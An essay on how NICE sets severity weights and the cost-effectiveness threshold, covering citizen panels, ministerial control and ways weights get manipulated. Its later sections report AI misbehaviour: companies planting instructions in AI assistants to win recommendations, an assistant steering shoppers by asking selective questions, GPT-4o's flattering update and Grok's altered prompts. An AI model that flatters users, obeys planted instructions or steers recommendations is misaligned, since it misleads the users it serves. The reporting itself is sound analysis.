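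In November 2008, the NICE Citizens Council considered when NICE should approve treatments that cost more than its threshold allows. The Council's *Departing from the threshold* (2008) lists the circumstances and the number of members who supported each, including 24 for life-saving treatments, 23 for illness caused by NHS negligence and 22 for treatments for children. These counts measure support for each exception, but they are not weights because they don't measure how much more the NHS should pay. Two exceptions with nearly equal support could warrant very different amounts.

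In May 2014, NICE asked its Citizens Council which values should guide tradeoffs between efficiency (getting the most benefit from the budget) and equity (sharing it fairly). The Council's *What are the societal values that need to be considered* (2014) lists 15 values, including both maximising total benefit and safeguarding the vulnerable, so it does not resolve the conflict. Members often struggled to balance individual rights, such as the right to drink alcohol, against the good of society, and found it difficult to say how the values should influence a tradeoff.

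Haslam, who chaired NICE at the time, said NICE was using the report's findings to update *Social Value Judgements*, and a NICE research director praised the Council for describing values in its own words. But *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* reports that later changes to *Social Value Judgements* reduced its importance. It also reports no evidence that the Council had met since 2015.

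### The 2025 dialogue on severe disease

NICE recruits a new group for each NICE Listens topic and hires outside contractors to run the workshops, but its staff, board and partners identify the topics. Earlier dialogues covered health inequalities, environmental sustainability and how NICE should choose subjects for its guidance. In 2025, NICE commissioned a research agency, The Social Agency, to find out what the public thought about giving extra weight to severe conditions.

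The agency recruited 30 people, and 23 completed all four workshops, which ran between July and September and took ten hours in total. Three of the seven who left had lost interest in the topic. Participants learned about QALYs, saw opportunity cost demonstrated with Lego bricks and questioned speakers with differing views of the severity modifier. Four of them each presented a different perspective, which gave participants a more balanced introduction than the 2008 Council had received.

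Many participants accepted from the start that health gains for people with severe conditions should count for more, because those people have the greatest need. A minority thought this was unfair to everyone else. The group could not agree on what made a condition severe, although pain, suffering and the risk of death came up most often.

In the third workshop, participants acted as a NICE committee and gave priority scores to four hypothetical treatments. The table compares their average scores with the multiplier that each condition would receive under NICE's rules:

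| Condition | NICE's multiplier | Average priority score |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Sickle cell disease | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Asthma | 1 | 7.0 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 1.2 | 4.9 |

Asthma scored well above pancreatic cancer, even though asthma would receive no extra weight. This does not prove that participants rejected the multipliers, because they were judging the treatments as well as the conditions. The cancer treatment would add only two months of life, which is at most 0.17 QALYs, or 0.2 with the 1.2 multiplier, so a low score is consistent with NICE's formula. Other reasons fit the formula less well. Many participants favoured the asthma treatment because it would help so many people, and the most common reason for favouring the treatment for spinal muscular atrophy was that the disease affects very young children.

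Participants found the multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7, and the cut-offs for receiving them, arbitrary. They could not see how NICE had chosen the numbers. Some suggested a sliding scale, which would remove the sudden jumps between levels, though somebody would still have to decide how steep to make it. Participants did not agree on whether the weights should be higher or the cut-offs lower. Some wanted more treatments for people in great need, while others feared that the extra money would come from other patients or go to drug companies.

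Hardly any participants had known that the NHS receives no extra money when NICE approves a treatment. Learning this made many of them less comfortable with giving extra weight to severity. Many concluded that NICE should use the severity modifier rarely, for highly effective treatments whose benefits could justify the care lost elsewhere. Participants were surprised that NICE does not know which services lose money, and some thought it could not make ethical decisions without knowing.

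Some participants also suggested raising NICE's standard threshold. They thought the modifier, which had applied in 35% of decisions over two and a half years, was used too often for an exception, and that the threshold should keep up with inflation. But a higher threshold also displaces other care, which was their worry about the modifier. NICE acknowledges this contradiction and notes that the threshold was outside the scope of the dialogue, so participants had received little information about it. The dialogue is therefore poor evidence of informed public support for the threshold increase that the government announced in December 2025, after the workshops had ended.

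Participants agreed more readily about which other factors should count. They strongly supported extra weight for treatments that stop a condition from becoming severe, and most wanted NICE to consider the burden on carers and the NHS. They disagreed about age. Most opposed extra weight for conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, but several participants, mostly younger people from ethnic minorities, thought this weight was essential for fair health care.

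NICE made no immediate change to the modifier. It recommended a larger study, with a representative sample of the English public, to test whether the weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values. NICE says on its page about the programme that the dialogue is informing this study, but gives no results.

### Whether a panel can make a weight legitimate

NICE consults panels because its committees have no authority to choose values on the public's behalf. These panels give only limited support to the conclusion that a weight becomes legitimate once a panel has discussed it.

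Their size is one reason. In 2006, three members changing sides would have reversed the 15–10 majority. Even if those 25 people had been a random sample, public support could plausibly have been anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The 24–2 vote on severity would be much harder to reverse, but opinions can also change over time. *Deliberative processes in health technology assessment of medicines*, a paper on Spain, cites an international forum that found views in such groups could vary markedly between members and over time. Most of the 2006 Council favoured helping the disadvantaged, while most of the 2025 group opposed counting disadvantage in the severity modifier. The questions were different, and the 2025 workshops took place during a period of anti-immigration protests, so it is hard to say whether public values had changed.

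A panel can also leave out the people with the most at stake. Of the 23 people who finished the 2025 dialogue, 13 had a disability or a long-term health condition. But many of the group's views concerned people at the end of life, whom the organisers could not expect to attend workshops over several weeks. The agency interviewed patient advocates beforehand and used their accounts to write fictional case histories, though these are a limited substitute for including such patients.

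As sponsor, NICE controls much of the discussion, but panel members also influence it. NICE set the objectives of the 2025 dialogue and commented on the materials, and some of its staff silently observed the workshops. Before the 2008 meeting, the Council had suggested discussing the QALY, and 18 of its 26 members then voted for a general review of it, which NICE had not asked them about. In 2025, participants asked for more information on how the modifier worked in practice, and NICE arranged for two committee members to speak to them. Seventeen of the 20 participants who completed the final questionnaire agreed that the workshops had been fair and balanced.

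Participants were less sure that anyone would act on their advice. Only 10 of the 20 agreed that their input would make a difference to how NICE makes decisions about severity. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that NICE's decisions ultimately rest on the values its Board endorses, and that the Council's advice is only one influence on those values. If the Board can reject a panel's advice, it is still responsible when it accepts it, and it owes the public its own reasons either way.

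Even a large panel whose decisions were binding would not settle whether a value is right. *Moral and Social Values in Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* points out that a widely shared preference can be racist or otherwise unethical, so a popular weight still needs a moral justification.

Defenders of panels can accept much of this, because they do not think producing numbers is a panel's main job. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* argues that decision makers should care about people's reasons as well as their choices. NICE's account of its methods in 2025 fits this view. NICE says a dialogue can indicate whether people find the weights too high or too low, but is unsuitable for identifying better values.

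Participants' reasons are useful because other people can examine them. Some participants in 2025 opposed extra weight for short extensions of life because they assumed dying patients would prefer palliative care. NICE can check this assumption by asking patients. Those who opposed extra weight for disadvantaged groups often feared a public backlash, a political judgement that may not last. In a survey that recorded only people's choices, both answers would look like settled values.

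This reply defends panels convincingly, but someone else still has to choose the number. Participants thought that young people deserved a fair chance of a long life and that society also had a duty to the old, but neither reason determines how much a year of life should count at each age. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* adds that researchers agree little on what makes public involvement successful, so even the quality of the reasoning is hard to judge.

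For an AI agent, a panel would probably be most useful in deciding what a privacy weight should cover. A developer could show members cases in which the agent exposes records to save time, and ask which they would accept and why. If they objected mainly to the exposure of medical records, the developer could treat those separately instead of raising the weight on all records. The developer should be more careful about following the 2008 Council's advice to take a value "into consideration" without a formula. That advice relied on a committee that could discuss each case and publish its reasons, whereas an agent may have to decide within seconds, with nobody watching.

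## Who has the authority to fix the number

NICE asked panels for advice, but it designed the severity modifier itself. It also controlled the cost-effectiveness threshold until 2026, when ministers took the power to set it. Both numbers affect patients who had no part in choosing them, so those patients need some reason to accept the choice.

### Four grounds for authority

Expertise gives people authority over questions that their training helps them answer. Economists can estimate better than ministers or patients how much health £10 million of NHS spending produces. But their training does not make them better at judging whether a year of life should count for more when the patient is very ill, which is why NICE's former chairman denied that its experts had any special legitimacy on social values.

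Elections give authority to people voters can remove. This suits choices between goods that no single agency looks after, such as health and jobs. But voters choose a government on hundreds of issues at once, and very few know the threshold.

Consent works well when a decision affects only the person who agrees to it, such as a patient accepting the risks of an operation. It hardly works for a threshold, because when the NHS pays for a new drug, NICE does not know which other patients will lose care, so nobody can ask them. Patient groups can speak for people with a particular disease, but those people usually stand to gain.

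A fair procedure can give people a reason to accept a decision even when they disagree about what justice requires. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed this idea in the late 1990s and called it "accountability for reasonableness". They set four conditions:

- **Publicity:** the decision makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting varied health needs with limited money.
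- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the decision makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the decision makers meet the other conditions.

Daniels and Sabin had private American health insurers in mind as well as public bodies, so the conditions could also apply to an unelected body such as an AI company. Relevance is the hardest condition to apply, because fair-minded people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. Two committees could also meet all four conditions and still settle on different severity weights, such as 1.5 and 2.

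### How the severity modifier works

NICE measures severity by how much future health people lose under current NHS care. *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2026) explains NICE's two measures. Both start from the QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives. NICE discounts these QALYs, so later years count for less.

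absolute shortfall = QALYs expected in the general population − QALYs expected with the condition

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall / QALYs expected in the general population

Each measure has two cut-offs, and the committee uses whichever measure gives the higher weight:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 12 QALYs | Under 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to under 18 QALYs | 0.85 to under 0.95 |
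| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 0.95 or more |

Suppose a group of older patients would expect 10 more QALYs without their condition, and current care leaves them with 0.6. They lose 9.4 QALYs, so their proportional shortfall is 0.94 and the weight is 1.2. If current care leaves them with 0.5 instead, the shortfall is 0.95 and the weight is 1.7. At a threshold of £30,000, this difference of 0.1 QALYs, or about five weeks in full health, raises the acceptable price per unweighted QALY from £36,000 to £51,000.

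A small change in an estimate can therefore determine whether a treatment receives extra weight. Wailoo and colleagues found one decision since 2022 in which a drug combination for lung cancer received no extra weight under the new rule but would probably have qualified for it under the old end-of-life rule. The combination's proportional shortfall was just below 0.85.

The two measures favour different ages. A five-year-old who can still expect about 12.5 QALYs under current care can qualify on absolute shortfall, despite losing only about half the normal expectation. From about age 62, people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left, so in practice they can qualify only on proportional shortfall. In the appraisals before 2022, every decision with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs concerned patients under 20, while average proportional shortfall peaked soon after 60. By choosing these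 measures, NICE also chose how much priority to give the young and the old, although age does not appear in the table of cut-offs.

### Where 1.2 and 1.7 came from

NICE based these weights on its past decisions because it wanted to replace the end-of-life rule without raising spending. It used 364 decisions, plus 100 it added after a consultation, to choose cut-offs and weights that would keep the average weight per decision about the same.

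Of those 464 decisions, 81 met the end-of-life criteria. Giving those a weight of 1.7 and the rest a weight of 1 produces an average weight of about 1.12. Under the severity modifier, 290 decisions would get a weight of 1, 136 would get 1.2 and 38 would get 1.7, for an average of 1.116.

Many other weights would have met this target. With the same cut-offs, weights of 1.1 and 2.06 also average 1.116, but would give much more to patients with the most severe conditions. Weights of 1.3 and 1.34 have the same average too, but would hardly separate these patients from the group below. The spending target fixes only the average, so it doesn't settle the ethical question of how to share out the extra weight.

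The change also moved priority from some patients to others. Of the decisions that had met the end-of-life criteria, 72% would have had their weight drop from about 1.7 to 1.2, 9% would have lost all their extra weight, and 20% would have kept 1.7. Among the other decisions, 26% would have received a higher weight, usually 1.2.

Wailoo and colleagues checked whether NICE had used the weights as often as it expected. They studied 555 decisions from 2009 to 2024. The 464 older decisions would have had a mean weight of 1.116 under the new rule, and the 91 decisions NICE made under it had a mean of 1.125. The difference is not statistically significant, so the study does not support the drug industry's complaints that NICE was applying the modifier less than planned.

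Four of the six authors work at NICE, and they relied on confidential data that outsiders cannot check. An equal average weight does not guarantee equal spending, because the calculation counts every decision once, whether the drug treats 50 patients or 50,000. Wailoo and colleagues call this a pragmatic simplification. If the drugs with extra weight have more patients than before, spending will rise while the average stays the same.

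NICE relied on expertise to calculate the average, but expertise cannot justify paying 42% more for a QALY at a shortfall of 0.95 than at 0.94. Election supports the weights only indirectly, because Parliament made NICE responsible for its own methods in 2012 but no elected body chose the weight of 1.7. Consent doesn't support the weights either, since many dying patients lost priority and participants in NICE's 2025 dialogue found the numbers arbitrary.

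NICE has a better case on procedure. It consulted on the modifier, published its reason for the weights, reviewed how often it used them and plans to test them in a public survey. Its case is weakest on relevance, because keeping the average unchanged is a good reason for a cautious transition but does not explain to a patient just below a cut-off why the line is there. NICE could reply that every cut-off leaves somebody just below it, and that numbers based on past practice are safer than invented ones. This is a fair defence of an interim rule, though it gets weaker the longer the rule stays in place without evidence of what the public values.

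### How ministers took control of the threshold

On 1 December 2025, the government announced that the threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States on medicines. The threshold had not changed for more than two decades. NICE (2025) expected to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year as a result of the increase.

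Ministers had no legal power to change the threshold when they announced the new one. NICE set its own methods and had to consult on them. But NICE immediately said it would pause any appraisal in which a treatment failed the old threshold but might pass the new one, so the announcement affected decisions before the law changed.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025) proposed to let ministers direct NICE on the threshold, and to free NICE from having to consult on changes that follow from such a direction. The consultation lasted five weeks and drew 203 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), its reply, gives the results on dropping the duty to consult:

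| Respondents | Responses | Opposed dropping the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals giving professional views | 80 | 61 (76%) |
| Organisations | 76 | 60 (79%) |
| Individuals giving personal views | 47 | 34 (72%) |
| All | 203 | 155 (76%) |

These people and organisations chose to respond, so the 76% figure does not measure public opinion, but all three groups were opposed by a wide margin. When the department asked whether the new power should be limited to the standard threshold, 57% disagreed. That result is harder to interpret because many of those who disagreed wanted ministers to have no power at all, while others, including many businesses, wanted ministers to have more.

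The government went ahead with both changes by amending *The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Constitution and Functions)* regulations of 2013. Since 24 March 2026, the health secretary has been able to direct NICE on the threshold for "a health technology undergoing appraisal". NICE can still choose to consult on how it carries out a direction, and it must still consult interested parties on each treatment.

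The government says that ministers still cannot dictate what NICE recommends. But the amended text does not expressly require the same threshold for every treatment, and a minister who set a separate threshold for one drug would come close to deciding whether NICE recommends it. In *Prescription Drugs*, health minister Merron (2026) told Parliament that there should be a "high bar" for changing the threshold and that the government intends to use the power rarely, but a later government could abandon that approach.

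Parliament had little influence on the outcome. The regulations went through the negative procedure, under which a minister's signature makes them law unless either House votes to annul them, usually within 40 days. The timeline in the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that two committees raised concerns. A House of Lords committee found that the government's explanatory material gave too little information to understand the policy's aim and how it would work.

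The other committee, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, has members from both Houses and checks the legal quality of regulations, not their merits. It reported these for making unexpected use of the power under which ministers issued them. It raised this type of concern about only 4 of the 1,324 instruments it examined in the 2024–26 session, according to its *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*. The regulations had already been in force for three weeks when it reported on 15 April. In the House of Commons, 38 MPs signed a motion to annul them, *Health and Social Care* (2026), but this motion and those in the Lords lapsed when the session ended on 29 April.

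### The case for elected control, and the reply

The government argues that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments, and is therefore a matter of public policy, separate from NICE's methods. It also wants the threshold to take account of industrial policy, economic growth and investment, which it considers matters for an elected government. NICE accepts much of this and, in its annual report (NICE, 2026), calls the thresholds "the manifestation" of the government's choice about how much to spend on health.

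The argument is strong on growth. Nobody at NICE has the standing to trade patients' health for investment by drug companies, and an elected government at least has to defend such a trade to voters. Defenders of the old arrangement also tend to overlook that its threshold, fixed in cash, became tighter every year without anybody deciding that it should. At 2.5% inflation, £30,000 loses about 39% of its value in 20 years.

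Some critics want ministers to have no role in setting the threshold. The Socialist Health Association's *Changes to NICE Regulations* (2026) argues that commercial or political considerations could lead the NHS to use its resources badly, and that an expert body focused on public health should decide. Such a body could estimate how much health would be lost under a higher threshold, but it could not use that expertise to determine whether more jobs or lower tariffs were worth that loss.

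A better objection is that the threshold does not determine how much the country spends on health. On a fixed budget, raising it only moves money from existing care to new drugs. If the earlier estimate of about £13,000 per QALY is right, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each QALY that the NHS buys at £35,000. In *Changes to NICE regulations Cost effectiveness threshold*, the Royal College of General Practitioners asked the government to fund the increase without passing the cost on to staff and other parts of the NHS. A government that did so would be deciding how much the country spends on health.

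On the duty to consult, the government says that NICE could not meaningfully consult on the substance of a direction because ministers would make the decision. That is a good reason for NICE not to run the consultation, but it does not excuse ministers from running one. The department had just consulted for five weeks on whether to take the power, then went ahead as proposed despite broad opposition, so consulting did not take the decision away from it. For future directions, it promises only to engage with interested parties "as appropriate".

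Elected ministers can therefore control the threshold and still follow a fair procedure. They could set it and publish, with each direction, the health they expect patients to lose and the investment they expect the country to gain. Patients whose care suffers might still reject economic growth as a reason, but they could see and dispute the government's estimate of the gain.

### What has happened since April 2026

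Wonder (2026) reports in *Changes to NICE's cost effectiveness thresholds take effect* that NICE was using the new range by 2 April 2026, and NICE's *Modular updates 2026* (2026) lists the change as complete. Before the change took effect, NICE reported that the department planned to leave the much higher threshold for very rare disease treatments unchanged.

The increase also made the severity modifier more expensive. At the top of the threshold range, a weight of 1.7 used to add £21,000 to the acceptable price of a QALY, and it now adds £24,500, for a total of £59,500. NICE had chosen the weights to leave spending unchanged, but their effect on spending depends on the threshold, which NICE no longer controls.

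Opponents tried again in the new parliamentary session with a motion to revoke the regulations. It had 18 signatures by mid-July (UK Parliament, 2026), and the regulations remained in force. Also in July, the Department of Health and Social Care published *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026), agreed with NICE to clarify how its actions should support growth. Economic policy may therefore influence NICE's work beyond the threshold.

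Early evidence on the effects comes from the drug industry. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) estimated in November that the higher threshold could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). To judge the policy as a whole, the public would also need an estimate of how many patients lose other care.

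### The public valuations behind the QALY

Ministers can set the price of a QALY, but NICE still decides how to count QALYs. NICE changed its counting method in 2026 as well, and for some patients this could have a larger effect than the new threshold.

The questionnaire behind the QALY is called the EQ-5D, and a table called a value set converts its answers into a score. The older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three possible answers per question, and the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five. The value set for the older version was based on public valuations from the 1990s. NICE argued that the population, health care and public awareness of health had all changed since then, so people's views of what matters had probably changed as well.

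The new value set generally gives higher scores to poor health. Suppose the score for living with a certain illness rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A drug that gives patients one more year with the illness now produces 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5. A drug that relieves the illness completely for a year, without extending life, now produces 0.4 QALYs instead of 0.5. The life-extending drug looks better and the other looks worse, even though the effects of both drugs are the same as before.

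EEPRU tested the effect on 39 past decisions. NICE's *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set* gives the results:

| Type of medicine | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

A cancer drug that cost £38,000 per QALY under the old value set would cost about £33,400 after the median change, below the new upper limit of £35,000. A migraine drug that cost £20,000 per QALY would cost about £31,800, moving it from the bottom of the old range to the upper half of the new one, even though the range has gone up by £5,000. The choice between options A and B changed in a similar way when the designer moved the worst case on the privacy scale without changing the weights.

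The figure for medicines that do not extend life is uncertain because it comes from only 11 estimates, for conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. Most of these drugs produced very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could offset much of the increase in cost per QALY. Severity weights are less sensitive to the new value set. A separate analysis for NICE found they would stay the same in most appraisals.

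NICE followed a more open procedure for this change than ministers had to follow for the threshold. It published the expected effects, consulted from 15 April to 27 May 2026, and confirmed the new value set on 27 August. It can also claim some public authority for the numbers, since they come from the judgements of ordinary people rather than its own staff.

Most of the people who supply those judgements are not the patients who gain or lose from them. NICE requires valuations that reflect the general population, so people who have never had severe migraine help decide how much relief from it is worth. The usual defence is that taxpayers fund the NHS and any of them could become ill. A migraine patient might reply that people who have to imagine the condition will misjudge it.

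NICE does not expect the change to reduce patients' access to these treatments much, but it bases this partly on confidential price data that patients cannot examine. The ABPI is less confident, and its own study of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face restrictions (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The ABPI has an interest in that conclusion because it represents the companies that sell these medicines. The first appraisals to use the new value set will be a better test of the effect on access.

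## How weights can be manipulated

People with a stake in a decision can influence a weight without authority over it. They can misreport the weight they want, choose weights after seeing which option those weights favour, adjust the inputs so that a fixed weight produces the result they want, or lobby whoever sets the weight. Lobbying usually leaves a public record, but misreporting is much harder to detect because nobody else knows what weight a person wants.

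### Misreporting a preferred weight

Suppose five companies share a scheduling service and must agree on one privacy weight. They want 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If they report honestly and the service takes the mean, the weight is 0.48. The company that wants 0.7 can report 1.0 instead, which raises the mean to 0.54, closer to what it wants. If the service took the median, the weight would be 0.5 in both cases.

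The other companies can exaggerate too. If the two that want the least privacy report 0, the two that want the most report 1, and the middle one reports 0.5, the mean is 0.5 and no company can do better by changing its report. That is a reasonable weight, but the reports no longer show what four of the five companies want.

With the median, the company that wants 0.7 has no reason to lie. Any report above 0.5 leaves the median unchanged, and a report of 0.3 would lower it to 0.4.

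Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved a general version of this result. It applies when the options lie on a line and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite point in either direction. Moulin showed that if a voting rule treats all voters alike, never picks an option when there is another that everyone prefers, and never rewards lying, then it picks the median of the voters' ballots and some fixed extra ballots. There are always fewer extra ballots than voters.

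The regulator can change the result a lot through its choice of extra ballots. If it adds four ballots at 1 to the five companies' reports, the median of all nine is 0.7, the highest weight any company wanted. If it adds two at 0 and two at 1, they cancel out and the median is 0.5. No company gains by lying in either case.

The median is also vulnerable to extra voters. If the company that wants 0.7 registers two subsidiaries that each report 1.0, the median of the seven reports is 0.6.

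Similar incentives exist when developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case, one strategic participant can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the proof, this participant exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. With five participants, a method that never rewards lying can achieve only a fifth of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, but the paper proposes a median-based method that nearly removes the incentive to lie under extra assumptions. The paper gives no evidence that anyone has manipulated a model in this way.

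### When several weights must add up to one

Moulin's result covers a single weight. With three or more weights that must add up to one, taking the median of each can give a total other than one. Suppose three companies report these weights:

| | Speed | Privacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Company 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Company 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

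The medians add up to only 0.9. Scaling them up to a third each makes them add up to 1, but it also makes lying worthwhile again. If company 1 reports 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the scaled weights become 0.353, 0.294 and 0.353. The gaps between these weights and the ones company 1 really wants add up to 0.51, compared with 0.53 if it had been honest.

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that removes this incentive. For each criterion, the method adds one more ballot than there are voters. It starts these extra ballots at 0 and raises them until the medians add up to 1. In one version the extra ballots stay evenly spaced, and in this example they stop at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each median is then 1/3, and company 1's false report no longer changes the result.

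The method assumes that people judge a result by adding up the gaps between its weights and the weights they wanted, counting every criterion equally. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the guarantee of truthfulness fails for a broader range of preferences. A company that cares far more about privacy than about speed might therefore still gain by lying.

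Designers also have to choose between other desirable properties. Suppose 100 people want all the weight on speed and 99 want it all on privacy. The rule that minimises the total gap between the chosen weights and people's preferences puts all the weight on speed, while a proportional rule would divide it almost equally. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no rule can be proportional, never reward lying, and never miss a change that would help someone and hurt nobody. A deployer that wants honest reports must therefore give up one of the other two properties.

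### Choosing weights after seeing the result

On the 100-record scale, equal weights favour option A in the company's choice between A and B. Option B exposes fewer customer records, so it wins once the privacy weight passes 0.57. A manager who wants B for some other reason can set that weight at 0.6, which looks moderate, and present B as the result of the calculation.

Reddy and colleagues recommend similar arithmetic, working backwards from a decision to the weights it would require. This is honest if the committee shows everyone the tipping point, but the manager in this example hides it. The company could prevent this by fixing the weight before anyone scores the options, or by publishing the tipping point with the decision. It could also require the manager to keep using the 0.6 weight in later cases, where it may favour an option the manager dislikes.

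NICE openly fitted its severity weights to a target, which was to keep the average weight steady. It had to do this because it may not introduce changes that raise costs without the health department's agreement. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) describes this approach as pragmatic. Anyone could criticise the target, and there is no sign that NICE chose the weights to help or block a particular drug.

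A company can also influence a user's weights by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about a feature on which the favoured product excels. It might ask how much battery life matters but never mention price. The user answers truthfully and the assistant follows the answer, yet it recommends a worse product. The study used synthetic data, so it shows that the method can work, but not that any shop uses it.

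### Adjusting the inputs

Even when a weight is fixed, people can influence the estimates it applies to, and sharp cut-offs make this more tempting. For older patients who would expect 10 more QALYs without their disease, cutting the estimate of what they have left under current care from 0.6 to 0.5 QALYs raises the severity weight from 1.2 to 1.7. If a new drug would give them 2 QALYs in total, its weighted gain rises by 52%, from 1.68 (1.4 × 1.2) to 2.55 (1.5 × 1.7).

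The weight for treatments of very rare diseases depends on the estimated benefit, rising from 1 to 3 as the gain per patient goes from 10 to 30 QALYs. If the true gain is 15 QALYs, the weight should be 1.5, giving a credit of 22.5 before discounting. A company that estimates 20 QALYs would get a weight of 2 and a credit of 40, so overestimating the gain by a third raises the credit by 78%.

In *Clinical and Economic Factors Underlying QALY Weights and Severity Modifiers*, Seleiro, Menon and colleagues, who work for a consultancy and a drug company, reviewed 30 recent appraisals of such treatments. NICE's committees applied an extra weight in 16 of them, and a weight of at least 2 in only four. The committees' weights usually differed from those the companies had submitted, and in two cases the committee reduced the weight because the QALY gain was uncertain.

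This is evidence that committees check companies' figures, but not that companies manipulate them. Very rare diseases have few patients to study, so a company and a committee can easily reach different estimates even if both are honest. But companies have a financial reason to prefer the higher estimate, and a committee can correct an estimate only if it has enough evidence to question it.

The evidence of deliberate attempts to influence the inputs is clearer for AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found that 31 companies, all real businesses in fields including health and finance, had tried to plant instructions in people's AI assistants so that the assistants would favour them in future. The success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, so it is unclear how many recommendations changed.

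### The campaign to change the severity modifier

The drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, objected from the start to NICE's plan to keep the average severity weight unchanged. Early data gave it some reason to complain. *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* (Wailoo, 2024) reports that fewer of the first year's 57 topics qualified for extra weight than NICE had expected.

NICE then reviewed 91 decisions published up to July 2024. Committees had applied extra weight in 35% of them, compared with 18% of past decisions under the old end-of-life rule, but the average weight had hardly changed. NICE's board concluded that the modifier was working as intended and kept it as it was.

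Two months later, the ABPI publicised the Office of Health Economics survey, in which respondents' concern for severity began well below NICE's cut-offs. The ABPI's announcement, *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions*, urged the government to step in so that NICE could apply the modifier "more ambitiously". It does not mention that the ABPI had paid for the survey, although NICE's review does.

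There is no evidence that the funding shaped the survey's results. The researchers used the question order that they expected to produce lower weights, and a team trying to please its sponsor would probably have chosen the other order.

The two sides also counted the modifier's use differently. One appraisal topic can contain several decisions, for example about different groups of patients. NICE counts every decision, while the ABPI counts topics. When NICE tried both methods on its own data, they pointed in opposite directions:

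| What is counted | Average weight under the old rule | Average weight since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1.122 | 1.125 |
| Topics | 1.157 | 1.102 |

NICE has the better reason for its choice, because it had also counted decisions when it designed the modifier. But its review could easily have missed a real fall, because NICE had only 91 recent decisions and estimated that it would need more than 400 to detect a difference of 0.05. The review found no sign of underuse, but it could not rule out a modest amount.

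The ABPI also argued that lower cut-offs need not cost the NHS more, because companies repay spending on branded medicines above an agreed limit. This is a serious reply to the worry about displaced care, but an incomplete one, because the repayments don't cover the staff time and tests that go with the medicines. NICE would still need the health department's agreement to any change that raised costs.

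The campaign did not change the cut-offs. The government later raised the threshold as part of the US trade deal, which increased the value of every severity weight. Protecting one number from lobbying does little good if another number that affects the same price is easier to change.

### Changed settings in deployed AI systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

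A change in the balance of rewards during training appears to have caused this. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

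Adding new signals can reduce a weight's influence even if nobody lowers the weight itself. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 4 and the others add up to 1, so it makes up 80% of the total weight. Adding two new signals with a weight of 1 each reduces its share to 57%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday. This seems to have been a mistake rather than manipulation, but it shows that a company can shift a model's values for hundreds of millions of people without realising it before release.

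People at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, directly changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several incidents. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee, said that Musk was not involved and reversed the change. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt.

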